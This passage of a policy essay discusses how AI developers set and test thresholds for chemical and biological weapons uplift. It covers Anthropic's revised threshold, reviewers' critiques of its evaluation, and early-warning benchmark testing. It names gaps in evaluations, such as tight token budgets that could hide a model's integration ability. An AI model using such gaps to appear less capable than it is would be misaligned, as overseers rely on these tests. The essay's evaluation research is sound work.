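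The Frontier Model Forum does consider experts, warning that sophisticated groups may be particularly interested in agents that coordinate complex biological work while reducing delays and the risk of detection. A threshold could specify skill, number of people, money and time separately. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example that specifies most of these: a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. An evaluator could then keep the skill and money fixed and ask how few people the project needs with AI.

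Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest to covering whole projects. A model reaches this threshold if it would let a well-resourced team design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have to. But the test is whether the model replaces scarce expertise, so a model that only helped competent scientists work together much better might not count.

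The earlier wording might have covered that case more easily. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier threshold concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" in general, and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold in May to match the threat it has in mind more closely. The revision is reasonable if rare expertise is the main barrier, but the history of weapons programmes suggests that some teams with plenty of expertise failed because they couldn't combine it.

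The threshold for novel weapons now matters most for Anthropic's newest models, because the company already treats several of them, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this higher threshold. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed, but criticised how much the conclusion depends on the subjective judgements of a few experts. They noted that fewer than ten may have taken part and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also objected that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had arranged such reviews for other dangers.

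The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which the model had a budget of one million tokens. They estimated that people doing the same task had two to ten times the resources. A tight budget could especially hide the ability to integrate, because an agent needs time to try something, notice that it failed and try again. For example, the same model got much further in AISI's simulated attacks with a larger budget.

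Anthropic's conclusion may still be right. The reviewers mainly doubt whether the same methods will work for more powerful models. A direct test of the threshold would compare teams that have a world-leading specialist with similar teams that have the model instead. To cover coordination as well, it would add teams that have both, and scientists working alone with only the model. Because there are so few such specialists in the world, the trial would have to use a harmless field with more experts to recruit.

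### Isolated tests as early warnings

Even if the coordination hypothesis is true, isolated tests are worth keeping, partly because companies sometimes have to act within days. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, citing expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. A trial like Active Site's takes eight weeks in the laboratory alone, and by the time its results appear, developers may have released better models.

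Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmarks to forecast the results of human trials, which are more expensive. Researchers would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run a human trial if the estimate crossed a set limit. But most past trials used chat models, which may have helped people mainly by supplying knowledge. If newer agents help mainly with integration, the old relationship would underestimate their effect. The forecast should therefore include tests of long projects, and researchers should check it against new human trials more often when agents change quickly. There is also very little data for fitting the forecast, since some of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list didn't report a usable uplift figure.

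Such warnings would fit into Google's policy. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of a wider risk assessment, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked" capability levels, which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. A jump in scores on isolated tests, or on a cheap test of integration such as a long simulated task with no human participants, could trigger a whole-project test in the same way.

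Isolated tests are most informative when a model fails them, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a step is unlikely to teach a novice to do it. This reasoning is weaker for skilled users, who may need no teaching and gain mainly from an agent's coordination of the project. Success is also becoming less informative. On a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, all 13 models that Reflection AI compared scored above the human expert reference, so scoring above it no longer distinguishes one model from another.

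Evaluators can also use isolated tests to explain a result from a larger one. If a new model can finish whole projects that an older model couldn't, they can test the older model on each step to see whether the gain came from one skill or from integrating the steps. A safeguard at one step might help if the gain came from that skill, but if it came from integration, blocking requests about any single step would do little to prevent misuse.
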